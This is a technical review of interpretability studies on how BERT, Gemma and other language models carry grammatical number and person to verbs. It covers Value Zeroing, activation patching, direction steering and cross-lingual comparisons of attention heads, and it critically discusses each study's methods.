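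$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{y_i \cdot y_i^{\neg j}}{\lVert y_i \rVert \, \lVert y_i^{\neg j} \rVert}$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Mohebbi and colleagues rescale the scores to add up to one across all the words in a sentence. A word's final score is therefore its share of the total, and the scores in a layer add up to one even if that layer hardly changes the vector.

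Mohebbi and colleagues wanted to measure how the model mixes information under its normal attention pattern, which deleting or masking the word would change.

The score also covers the parts of the layer after attention, including the feed-forward network. Attention weights alone can be misleading because heads often concentrate on uninformative tokens such as punctuation. Mohebbi and colleagues cite a finding that frequent tokens with higher weights tend to have shorter value vectors. A comma can therefore receive most of a head's weight but add almost nothing to its output.

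The method leaves the residual stream unchanged. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that in models like BERT, each layer mostly preserves the vector already at a position and adds relatively little from other words. Mohebbi and colleagues object that the preserved vector already contains information from other words, added by earlier layers. This also limits their own score, because if the subject's number reached the verb's position in layer 3, the score for layer 8 may not show that the vector still contains it.

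### Five sets of sentences with marked cues

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences from *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs each, generated from templates. They chose five agreement sets on which models were known to be accurate. They used an automatic parser to mark the target and the cue in each sentence, then replaced the target with a blank for the model to fill.

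| Type of agreement | Example | Cue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | *Many teenagers were helping ___.* | *teenagers* | *themselves* or *herself* |
| Determiner and noun | *Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums.* | *museums* | *these* or *this* |
| Determiner and noun, with adjective | *Sara noticed ___ white hospitals.* | *hospitals* | *these* or *this* |
| Subject and verb, with attractor | *The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne.* | *pictures* | *do* or *does* |
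| Subject and verb | *Kristen ___ fixed this chair.* | *Kristen* | *has* or *have* |

The five sets yielded 4,276 sentences. Half were used for fine-tuning (further training on the task) and half for the tests. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards.

Only the set with *The pictures of Martha* places an attractor between the cue and the target. In the other four examples, no other noun is closer to the blank than the cue. The determiner examples have the singular names *Jeffrey* and *Sara* before a plural target, but the cue follows the blank directly or after one adjective. The chosen sets also leave out BLiMP's sentences with attractors in relative clauses, such as *The sisters who met Cheryl bake*. *BLiMP* reports that a large version of GPT-2 was 22 points less accurate with an attractor than without one.

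Mohebbi and colleagues pooled the five sets and measured how much of each method's score fell on the cue. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the transformed value vectors did clearly better, and Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than any other method of measuring context mixing. Value Zeroing had the same advantage in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two models related to BERT.

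In *The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus*, the fine-tuned BERT correctly chose *were* over *is*. Value Zeroing gave the highest score to *pictures*, which was the word that mattered, since blanking it out removed nearly all of BERT's confidence in *were*. Methods based on attention weights tended to pick out a marker that BERT adds to the start of every input, and those based on the output's sensitivity to each word tended to pick the attractor *hat*.

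### Two checks on the scores

Mohebbi and colleagues knew that a method could match their expectations without being faithful to the model, so they compared the scores with two other measurements of BERT. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the vector at the blank was singular or plural, and tested whether the probe did better in the layers where a method gave the cue a larger share. For the second comparison, they blanked out one input word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct form fell, relative to the incorrect one. They compared these drops with each method's scores combined across all the layers.

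| Method | Probing, before fine-tuning | Probing, after | Blanking out, before | Blanking out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weights times lengths of value vectors | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All the figures are rank correlations for BERT. Value Zeroing has the highest in every column.

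The probing correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They compare only BERT's twelve layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. The probe's performance also rises across the layers, so any score that tends to rise too, for whatever reason, will correlate positively with it. Mohebbi and colleagues recognise this pattern in the sensitivity-based methods, whose scores fall towards the top layers and whose correlations reach −1.00. More convincingly, after fine-tuning, the probe improves most noticeably at layers 4 and 9, where the cue's share of the Value Zeroing score also rises. But a probe shows only that the vector contains grammatical number, not that BERT uses it.

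Blanking out a word does test the model's choice, and here the correlations are low. Squaring them gives 0.07 and 0.10, so the ranking by Value Zeroing accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the ranking by effect. Jain and Wallace found correlations of about this size between attention and the effect of removing a word, between 0.2 and 0.5 for most datasets. They called these results weak and counted them against attention. The models, tasks and types of rank correlation differ, so the figures do not show that attention did better in 2019 than Value Zeroing in 2023. But it would be inconsistent to treat 0.34 as a failure and 0.31 as proof of faithfulness.

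Low correlations do not prove the method wrong either. Most words in a short sentence have almost no effect on whether BERT chooses *do* or *does*, so their ranking may be little more than noise. A method could identify the one word that matters and still correlate poorly over the whole sentence. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues more generally that rank correlation is a poor way to judge such methods. Blanking out a word also changes the attention between the remaining words, which Value Zeroing was meant to avoid. A more informative measure would be how often the highest-scoring word is also the one whose removal most harms the prediction.

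### Why finding the cue does not prove that the model uses it

Mohebbi and colleagues conclude from the cue's high share that BERT uses the relevant cues, and they also treat it as evidence that Value Zeroing works better than other methods. The same result cannot support both conclusions. If researchers choose a method because it finds the expected word, that finding is no longer independent evidence about the model.

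They argue that BERT must have used the cue, because it is nearly always right and no other word in the sentence gives the answer. A faithful method should therefore find the cue. This argument is reasonable for *Kristen ___ fixed this chair*. But in *Many teenagers were helping ___*, *many* and *were* are also plural, so BERT could choose *themselves* without using *teenagers*.

Even when the cue is the only source of information about number, that information may reach the blank indirectly. If it passed through *of* in *The pictures of Martha ___*, a faithful score for the later layer would be high for *of* and low for *pictures*. That score would fail the test even though it is correct.

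The sentences also make it hard to distinguish grammar from proximity. A method that gave high scores to nearby nouns would find the cue in most of the examples, and Mohebbi and colleagues do not include such a method for comparison. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates often produce sentences with little structural variety. The set with attractors could help distinguish the two explanations, but only if its results were reported separately.

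Sentences in which BERT chooses the wrong verb would be a better test. If the score is faithful, the attractor should have a larger share in these sentences than in similar ones that BERT gets right. A method could not pass this test just by finding the grammatical cue, because BERT's error suggests that it relied on a different word. At 96% accuracy, BERT would make few such errors, but harder sentences with attractors would produce more.

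### A change in the vector is not a change of verb

Cosine distance measures how far a vector turns, but not in which direction. Suppose the output at the blank has just two components. The first measures the preference for *are* over *is*, and the second represents tense. Let the original output be (1, 1).

| Value set to zero | New output | Score before rescaling | Preference for *are* |
|---|---|---|---|
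| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Plural subject | (0, 1) | 0.29 | 0 |
| Word that indicates tense | (1, 0) | 0.29 | 1 |
| Singular attractor | (2, 1) | 0.05 | 2 |

The subject and the word that indicates tense receive the same score, although only the subject affects the choice between *are* and *is*. The attractor also receives a positive score, but removing it makes the model prefer the correct verb more strongly. Unlike a logit difference, the score cannot distinguish a word that supports the correct form from one that works against it.

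Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), two of whom helped develop Value Zeroing, later studied pronouns in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* They note that the Value Zeroing score does not show whether the model uses the information when it predicts a word, so they added a second intervention, value patching. In one example, a biography introduces Ron Masak as an *actor*, starts the next sentence with *He* and then refers to *his* work in the theatre. The model has to predict *his*, and the name, *actor* and *He* all indicate the gender. The researchers made a second version with a woman's name, *actress* and *She*. They then ran the model on the original text, replaced one word's value vector in one layer with the corresponding vector from the second version, and measured how much the probability of *his* fell.

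Value patching is the counterpart of the weight swap in GPT-2, because it keeps the attention weights and changes only the information the model takes from a word. It therefore suits number agreement, where value vectors probably carry most of the relevant information.

In this study, both measurements showed that BERT relied most on the first cue in the text and GPT-2 on the last. Their agreement supports Value Zeroing as a guide to which words matter, at least for these texts, but it does not show that the models use grammar. All the cues in a biography refer to the same person and indicate the same gender, so GPT-2 would also do well by following the most recent gendered word. A text that mentioned a second person of the other gender between the last cue and the target could distinguish these possibilities, as an attractor does for verbs.

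Researchers have since used Value Zeroing beyond grammar. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) applies it to systems that transcribe speech before translating it, to test whether the translation depends on the audio or the transcript. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) compares it with other methods for explaining translations. The speech study calls Value Zeroing more reliable than inspecting attention weights and interprets its scores as showing which input the model relies on. Amirzadeh and colleagues thought the scores alone could not support that interpretation.

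One intervention can change a layer's output more than another but change the model's final output less. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) examines transformers that control a robot's movements and compares two ways of removing the marker at the start of the input. On average, masking the marker changed the attention layer's immediate output more than zeroing the marker's value vector did, because masking also strengthened the contributions of the other tokens. But masking changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations, because the later layers and processing steps reversed the order of the two effects. The same could happen between one layer of BERT and its choice of verb, and a score based only on the layer's output would not show it.

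## Patching attention heads in Gemma for English and Spanish

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used activation patching on Gemma 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They wanted to know which components carry the subject's number to the verb, and whether these are the same in English and Spanish. They chose Gemma partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many non-English words as single tokens, which makes it easier to build pairs of sentences whose words line up one to one.

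### The English experiment

Gemma receives the beginning of a sentence and has to predict the verb, given here in brackets:

> *The executive that embarrassed the manager* (*has*)
> *The executives that embarrassed the manager* (*have*)

Ferrando and Costa-jussà patch the plural sentence by replacing one head's output at the last word, *manager*, with that head's output at the same word in the singular sentence. They then measure the logit difference, *has* minus *have*, averaged over many pairs. This difference should be negative for a plural subject, so patching a head that carries the subject's number should raise it.

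Before patching single heads, the researchers patched larger parts of the model to trace where it carries information about the subject's grammatical number. In the early layers, replacing the vector at the subject strongly shifts the prediction towards the other verb form. Information about number reaches the last position mainly through the attention block of layer 13.

Patching the heads one at a time identified three that matter:

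| Head | Effect on the correct form | Where it attends from the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 13-7 (head 7 of layer 13) | Supports it, with the largest effect of any head | Broadly over the sentence |
| 17-4 | Supports it | Mainly to the subject noun |
| 17-7 | Works against it | Not described |

This result is much clearer than the GPT-2 result, where the intervention probably swapped attention weights and no head had a consistent effect. The models and sentences differ, but one would expect this contrast if value vectors carry most of the information about grammatical number.

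### From the head to the verb

A patched head can affect the verb in two ways. It can add directly to the score of one verb form, or it can change what later components do. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the direct part separately. If $c$ is a component's output at the last position, and $u_{\text{has}}$ and $u_{\text{have}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to compute the two logits, the component's direct contribution to the logit difference is

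$$c \cdot u_{\text{has}} - c \cdot u_{\text{have}}$$

Most of the direct contribution comes from the feed-forward networks of layers 13 to 16, especially layer 13. The attention blocks of layers 13 and 17 also contribute directly, but less. Head 13-7 therefore seems to work largely by passing grammatical number to the feed-forward networks, which then favour one verb form.

In layer 13, a single neuron, number 2069, makes the largest contribution. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward network. In Gemma, its value is the product of two terms:

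$$n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}) \times (x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

Here $x$ is the vector the network receives, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are fixed weights, and $g$ is a function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The second term can have either sign, so the neuron can push the prediction in opposite directions. Neuron 2069 promotes *are* and *were* when it is positive, and *is*, *has* and *was* when it is negative.

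To connect the head to the neuron, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of the head's output with $w_{\text{in}}$. The product was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, as expected if the neuron gets the subject's number from this head. They found a similar pattern for other influential neurons. However, this method compares outputs with weights and does not intervene on the connection. A more direct test would patch the head's output only where it enters neuron 2069, while every other component still received the original output.

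### Finding the number direction

A head's output in Gemma is a long list of numbers, any of which could vary with the number of the subject, singular or plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked for a simpler description by using principal component analysis to find the direction along which the outputs of head 13-7 at the last position varied most. When they projected each output onto this direction, sentences with singular subjects fell on one side and those with plural subjects on the other.

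The analysis uses no labels for number, so it cannot fit the distinction as a trained probe can. But the sentences were built to differ in the subject's number, so it is less surprising that number is the largest source of variation. The result also does not rule out a second direction that carries some of the head's number information.

Results from another model suggest that the separation is still informative about the head. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), the source of the Gemma study's English sentences, compared methods for finding such directions in the residual stream, instead of a head's output, in a family of open research models called Pythia. In a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, replacing the whole vector on these sentences shifted the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of about 51, while changing it only along the first principal component shifted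 them by a factor of about 1.3. The residual stream contains so much other information that its main direction of variation has little to do with number. In Gemma's head 13-7, the main direction is number, which suggests that the head is fairly specialised, at least on these sentences.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) likewise localises number to a single dimension in a Pythia model.

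A single direction for number does not show whether the model marks singular and plural as opposites or marks only the plural and treats the singular as the default. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average, so both schemes would produce two groups on opposite sides of zero. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) argue that Pythia-70m, the smallest model they studied, marks only the plural. They broke each of the model's vectors down into a few active features and found that changing the plural features altered the verb more effectively than changing the singular ones. They report similar results for Gemma 2 2B.

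The evidence from the older Gemma 2B is mixed. The dot products with neuron 2069 have opposite signs for singular and plural subjects, which suggests a two-sided code. But neuron 1138 in layer 17 activates only when the subject is plural.

### Changing Spanish verbs with an English direction

For Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà had GPT-4 propose nouns and verbs, removed those that Gemma splits into several tokens, and built sentences in the style of the English ones. Their example means "The engineer(s) who helped the singer was/were":

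> *El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante* (*era*)
> *Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante* (*eran*)

Patching in Spanish gave nearly the same results as in English. Information about grammatical number again reached the last position in layer 13, heads 13-7 and 17-4 supported the correct verb, and head 17-7 opposed it.

The same head could still represent number differently in the two languages. To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction $d$ that they had found in the English sentences and added it to, or subtracted it from, the head's output $o$ in the Spanish ones:

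$$o' = o \pm \alpha d$$

The direction has length one, and $\alpha$, chosen on a separate set of examples, sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction made plural verbs more likely than singular ones after singular subjects, and subtracting it made singular verbs more likely than plural ones after plural subjects.

This shows that the direction has a causal effect, which the separation of singular and plural sentences could not show. The direction also does more than raise the scores of particular English words such as *have*, since *era* and *eran* are different words.

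The change is fairly specific to number. In one example with a singular subject, the ten most probable next words originally included *era*, *es* and *fue*, all singular forms of "to be". After the intervention, all three had dropped out of the top ten and the plurals *son* and *eran* had entered it. Common words such as *de*, *se* and *en* stayed near the top. Masking *que* in the French example had a much less specific effect, making both forms of the participle far less probable.

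Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report how a random direction of the same length affects the verb. They also tuned $\alpha$ to make the intervention work, so the altered output may lie outside the head's normal range. The experiment shows that a change along this direction is enough to reverse the verb, but not that the model normally relies on this direction alone.

The later steps are only partly the same in the two languages. The feed-forward network of layer 17 contributes more in Spanish than in English, and its neuron 1138 promotes plural verbs in several languages besides English, including *ont* ("have") in French and *avevano* ("had") in Italian. Neuron 2069 is less consistent for verbs outside the experiment. When its activation is negative, it promotes singular English verbs but also a few foreign plurals, including the Spanish *continúan* ("they continue"). The languages may share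 the direction but not all of the neurons that convert it into words.

### Two more Gemma models

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the patching in Gemma 7B, a larger model, and Gemma 2 2B, a model from the next generation. Each model had one main head whose outputs separated singular from plural along their first principal component.

| Model | Main head | Effect of the English direction on Spanish verbs |
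|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13-7 | Reverses the preference for both singular and plural subjects |
| Gemma 7B | 22-6 | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19-3 | Reverses it for plural subjects, only weakens it for singular ones |

The experiment does not distinguish between several possible explanations for the partial result in Gemma 2 2B. Other heads may carry enough information about grammatical number to outweigh the change, or the chosen strength may have been too low for singular subjects. If the model marks singular and plural differently, equal steps in opposite directions could also have unequal effects.

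Ferrando and Costa-jussà acknowledge that three related models are a narrow basis for a general claim. English and Spanish are also not very distant languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) has since compared agreement heads in 29 languages and five model families.

### Why the attention map is misleading

Someone looking for the agreement head from attention alone would probably have chosen 17-4, because it attends to the subject. Head 13-7 has a larger effect on the verb, but its attention is spread over the whole context. Ferrando and Costa-jussà mention a slight focus on "what", presumably meaning *that*, since the example sentences contain no *what*. Their maps account for the size of the value vectors, so this pattern is not just due to high attention weights on words that contribute almost nothing.

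A head can collect the subject's number without attending much to the subject if other words already carry it. Take an invented example in which positive values favour the plural:

| Word | *The* | *executives* | *that* | *embarrassed* | *the* | *manager* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Value | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contribution | 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

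The head's output is +0.4, which favours the correct *have*, but the subject contributes only +0.1. Setting the subject's value vector to zero would still leave +0.3. Patching the head's whole output reveals the head's importance because it replaces all the contributions, whichever words they come from.

### Words between the subject and the verb

The patching results from Gemma indicate that such an indirect route exists. In the middle layers, the vectors at *that* and *embarrassed* contain information from the subject, and patching them affects the choice between *has* and *have*. Both words are identical in the singular and plural sentences, so their vectors can differ only because attention has moved information from the subject to these positions. Patching therefore gives stronger evidence than a successful probe at *that* would.

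Gemma may represent the subject's number at *that* for a reason unrelated to the later verb. It predicts a next word at every position, and the word after *that* could be a verb that agrees with the subject, as in *the executives that are*. Once the information is there, a later head can use it for the main verb too.

Other models also move grammatical information in several steps. Arora and colleagues studied sentences in which an opening *no* makes a later *any* acceptable, such as *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any*. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the information that the sentence is negative passed through *that*, then the auxiliary *has*, and then the main verb. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) reports that number in BERT moves from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words.

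Hao and Linzen found that how the subject's number reaches the verb in BERT depends on the sentence. They reversed the number encoding in the model's vectors, either at every position or only at the subject. In sentences such as *The author that the teachers admire is happy*, only the subject shows its number. Reversing the encoding at the subject alone, in any of layers 0 to 6, made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time, so no other position held a copy that could correct the error. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the singular *admires* also shows the number. The same intervention had no effect in this sentence, even when they also applied it to *admires*, because the number had spread to other positions.

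The English *embarrassed* has the same form in the singular and the plural, but the Spanish *ayudó* and *ayudaron* agree with the subject, as do the articles *el* and *los*. The article, noun and verb therefore all change between the Spanish sentences, while only the noun changes in English. The model could choose *eran* by copying the number of *ayudaron*, without using the noun *ingenieros*. The patching results show that the final steps are similar in both languages, but the model may get the number from different words in each.

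### The right number and the right noun

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to identify which noun is the subject and then carry that noun's number to the verb. The experiments on head 13-7 explain much of the second step but little of the first. Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched individual heads only at the last position, so they did not identify the heads that bring the subject's number to *that* or *embarrassed*. The steering experiment does not show how the model identifies the subject either, because it changes the number after the model has selected a noun.

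Only one sentence in each pair contains an attractor. The sentences derive from a test suite in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), where the second noun always differs in number from the subject. Arora and colleagues changed this design so that only the subject differs within a pair. In the example above, *manager* is an attractor after *executives* but not after *executive*.

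This rules out the possibility that the model makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. That noun is the same in both sentences, so a model using this rule would produce the same verb form in both, and patching could not change it. The clear separation along the number direction also suggests that the head's output reflects the subject much more than the attractor, provided the attractors varied in number across the pairs, as they did in the original test suite.

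Several other surface heuristics work perfectly, however. The subject is always the first noun, and in a sentence like the example it is also the second word and comes immediately before *that*. Choosing the noun before *that* would be the English version of "the noun before *que*", the most accurate shortcut in the French experiments. The indirect route fits this shortcut well, since a head at *that* would only need to copy the number of the preceding word, and head 13-7 could then collect it from there. Prompts such as *The executives near the clerk that embarrassed the manager* would test this, because the main verb must be plural whichever noun the relative clause describes, but the noun before *that* is singular.

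Models show some signs of representing more than the number of nearby nouns. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov distinguish a feature for plural nouns from one for plural subjects of the main clause. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes features that detect a relative pronoun just after the subject, where the distracting clause begins. The features involved in agreement across a relative clause also overlap by more than 85% with those for agreement across a prepositional phrase. A model could use such features to keep the subject separate from the nouns that follow. But researchers name features by interpreting when they are active, and a feature they call "subject" might instead respond to the first noun of the sentence.

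Patching could also show whether head 13-7 receives its number after the model has selected the subject. The experimenter would change only the attractor, comparing *The executives that embarrassed the manager* with *The executives that embarrassed the managers*. If the head's output does not move along the number direction, the attractor's number has little influence on what the head passes on. If it does move, the head passes on a mixture of both nouns' numbers, and the correct verb depends on the subject's number contributing more.

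## Comparing agreement heads across 29 languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma uses largely the same heads for agreement in English and Spanish. This could be because both languages change the verb to match the subject, or because these heads link subjects to verbs in any language. Swedish can help separate the two explanations, since its present-tense verbs don't change with the subject (*jag talar* means "I speak" and *hon talar* means "she speaks"). Gidi and colleagues compared 24 languages with overt agreement in the present tense, four without it (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English, which marks only the third person singular. They used six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

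### The prompts

Each prompt names a verb and asks for one of its present-tense forms. In English it reads *Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He*, and the correct next word is *speaks*. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the pronoun, as in this Spanish pair:

| | Prompt | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | *Conjugación del verbo hablar en presente: Yo* | *hablo* ("I speak") |
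| Corrupted | *Conjugación del verbo hablar en presente: Tú* | *hablas* ("you speak") |

Gidi and colleagues tested four contrasts: "I" against "you", "I" against "he", "we" against "they", and "he" against "they". The first three are contrasts in person, and the last is a contrast in number, the feature that most other experiments on agreement test.

The two verb forms had to differ only in their last token. If a model splits *meto* ("I put") and *metes* ("you put") into *met* + *o* and *met* + *es*, the prompt includes *met* and the model has to choose the ending. Gidi and colleagues discarded pairs that split in different places, such as *conozco* and *conoces*, and items the model got wrong. They kept a language for a model only if at least 50 prompts remained, so the results for some models cover fewer than 29 languages.

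### Two measures of recovery

Gidi and colleagues patched one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured in two ways how far this restored the clean prediction. Let $c$ be the correct form for the clean prompt (*hablo*), $w$ the correct form for the corrupted prompt (*hablas*), and $z$ a logit. Target-logit recovery considers only the form $c$:

$$R_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}}(c) - z_{\text{corrupted}}(c)}{z_{\text{clean}}(c) - z_{\text{corrupted}}(c)}$$

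Minimal-pair recovery replaces $z(c)$ in this formula with the logit difference $z(c) - z(w)$, which gives the scale that Zhang and Nanda recommend.

Three invented heads show how the measures can disagree.

| Run | Logit of *hablo* | Logit of *hablas* | Difference | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 11 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
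| Head A patched | 10.5 | 9.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head B patched | 10.5 | 12.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head C patched | 9 | 8 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For head A, minimal-pair recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Head B raises the logits of both verb forms equally, so the difference between them doesn't change and only the target-logit measure detects the head's effect. Head C lowers the logit of the wrong form without changing that of the correct one, so only the minimal-pair measure detects its effect.

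Minimal-pair recovery is the better measure of agreement because it isolates the choice of ending. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a single logit can make a head look important when the head merely raises the logits of many words at once. Logits also have no fixed zero point, since adding 1 to all of them changes no probabilities. But minimal-pair recovery can't be calculated for Swedish, where *talar* is correct for both pronouns, so the logit difference is always zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Gidi and colleagues therefore needed the target-logit measure to include languages without agreement.

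### Comparing maps of important heads

Patching every head in turn gives a map of the model with one recovery score per head. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its map for each language has 1,024 numbers. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute value of each score and calculated the Pearson correlation between the maps for two languages. If $a_h$ and $b_h$ are the absolute scores of head $h$ in the two languages, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages over all heads, the correlation is

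$$r = \frac{\sum_h (a_h - \bar a)(b_h - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_h (a_h - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_h (b_h - \bar b)^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Gidi and colleagues compared maps only within the same model, because heads with the same number in different models don't correspond to each other.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it can reveal heads that work against the correct answer, like head 17-7 in Gemma. In these correlations, a head that supported the correct verb in Polish and opposed it in Czech would make the two languages look more alike.

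### Languages with agreement

Under minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between two languages with agreement was 0.59. It was positive for every contrast and in both patching directions.

| Contrast | Correlation in each direction |
|---|---|
| "I" and "you" (singular) | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| "I" and "he" | 0.60 and 0.64 |
| "he" and "they" | 0.56 and 0.54 |
| "we" and "they" | 0.52 and 0.50 |

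The contrast in number is slightly below average. The correlations vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across 11,622 comparisons, so some pairs of languages share much less than average.

Some heads are important for almost any task, so a correlation of 0.59 does not mean that 59% of the agreement mechanism is shared. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often each head of a small BLOOM model made a large contribution. The correlation was 0.72 between English and Chinese versions of a task that involved working out who receives an object, and 0.48 between that task and an unrelated one in English, putting verbs in the past tense. These figures use a different measure, so they cannot serve as a baseline for 0.59, but they show that two tasks with little in common can have fairly similar maps of head importance.

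Gidi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size or accuracy and how much it shared between languages. Further training to follow instructions also made little difference. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, similarity between languages tended to increase during training, though less smoothly under the minimal-pair measure.

### Languages without agreement as a control

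A head that only tracks the subject should matter in both Swedish and Spanish, while a head that helps produce the verb's ending should matter only in Spanish, because Swedish verbs don't agree with their subjects. If most of the important heads only tracked the subject, the two languages should have similar maps.

The maps were not very similar. Under target-logit recovery, the maps for two languages with agreement were much more alike than those for one language with agreement and one without, in every model family. The maps for languages without agreement were not especially similar to each other. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads across languages most when the languages require the same grammatical operation.

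English allows the same comparison within one language, because its verb stays the same in *I speak* and *you speak* but changes in *he speaks*. In all six models, the English maps resembled those of languages with agreement more closely when the context required the third person singular form than when the verb did not change. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1. A general difference between languages, such as the amount of English in the training data, cannot explain this result.

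The control has a weakness, however, because patching detects a head only if its output affects the prediction. A head might carry "first person" from *jag* to the next position in Swedish just as it does from *yo* in Spanish. If later layers did not use that information because Swedish verbs do not change with person, patching the head would hardly change the logit of *talar*. The head would then appear important only in Spanish, although it did the same thing in both languages. The control can therefore show that fewer heads affect the verb in Swedish, but not that the heads found in Spanish are specific to inflection.

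Noise could also lower the correlations. If *jag* and *du* ("you") make *talar* about equally likely, the clean and corrupted logits are nearly the same, and dividing by their small difference magnifies random variation. Two noisy maps correlate poorly even if the model uses the same heads in both cases. The same problem affects English when the verb does not change, so it could explain part of the increase in the third person singular.

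Splitting each language's prompts in half and correlating the two resulting maps would show how much of the difference is noise. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* includes such a check for single dimensions of the residual stream rather than attention heads. Depending on the construction, 63% to 95% of the most responsive units in one half of the English sentences were also among the most responsive in the other half, compared with 1% for randomly chosen units. Gidi and colleagues report no comparable check. Their control group is also narrow, since Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related.

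Zhang and colleagues used a similar control for tense, but they also zeroed the heads they found. English marks the past tense on the verb, as in *walked*, and Chinese does not. In a small Qwen model, head 19-4 was often active in the English task but not in the Chinese one. When they zeroed heads 19-4 and 19-5 together, present-tense verbs rose an average of 83 places in the English ranking of likely next words. Zeroing three other heads, which copy the verb from earlier in the prompt, harmed performance in both languages. This is stronger evidence that heads specialise, because it shows that some heads matter in both languages and others mainly for the English ending. The conjugation experiment is unlikely to find such copying heads, because the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same verb to copy.

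### Where the shared heads attend

Gidi and colleagues also measured where the most important heads attend from the last position of the prompt. The infinitive, the verb form named in the prompt, accounts for the share of attention that remains after the other two.

| Heads selected by | Languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair recovery | with agreement | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
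| Target-logit recovery | with agreement | 29.1% | 2.4% | 68.5% |
| Target-logit recovery | without agreement | 17.7% | 6.1% | 76.2% |

In languages with agreement, the important heads attend more to the pronoun, as expected if they retrieve its person and number. However, over two thirds of their attention goes to other tokens.

Heads that were among the 20 most important in two languages had similar attention patterns in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that these heads play the same role in both languages. But patterns this coarse can easily look similar, because most of the attention goes to the rest of the prompt in every group. The average profiles of languages with and without agreement, which Gidi and colleagues describe as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Comparing heads that matter in only one of the languages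 would show whether 0.93 is unusually high.

### A pronoun next to its verb

The prompts cannot show whether a model finds the subject through sentence structure, because the pronoun always comes directly before the verb. With no attractor present, a model that agrees the verb with the nearest noun or pronoun will always be correct. A model could also have learned that *yo* is often followed by a word ending in *-o*, without representing *yo* as a subject.

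If the verb form is a single token, the prompt ends with the pronoun, so information about person and number does not have to move between tokens. If the prompt ends with part of the verb, such as *met*, the information usually has to move only one or two tokens. A head that always attends to the previous token could often do this.

Agreement at this distance may also work differently from agreement when other words intervene. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the GPT-2 neuron experiments to French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In every language, the effects followed one pattern across the layers when the subject was next to the verb and another when words separated them. In GPT-2, this difference might reflect only the position from which the model predicts the verb, but that does not explain the difference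 in the study's BERT models, which always predict the verb from the position of the blank.

Mueller and colleagues also provide evidence that agreement between adjacent words involves more than memorised word pairs. They compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement with the 30 that had the largest effects on common English pairs such as *coaxial cable*. The two sets barely overlapped, even when the subject was adjacent.

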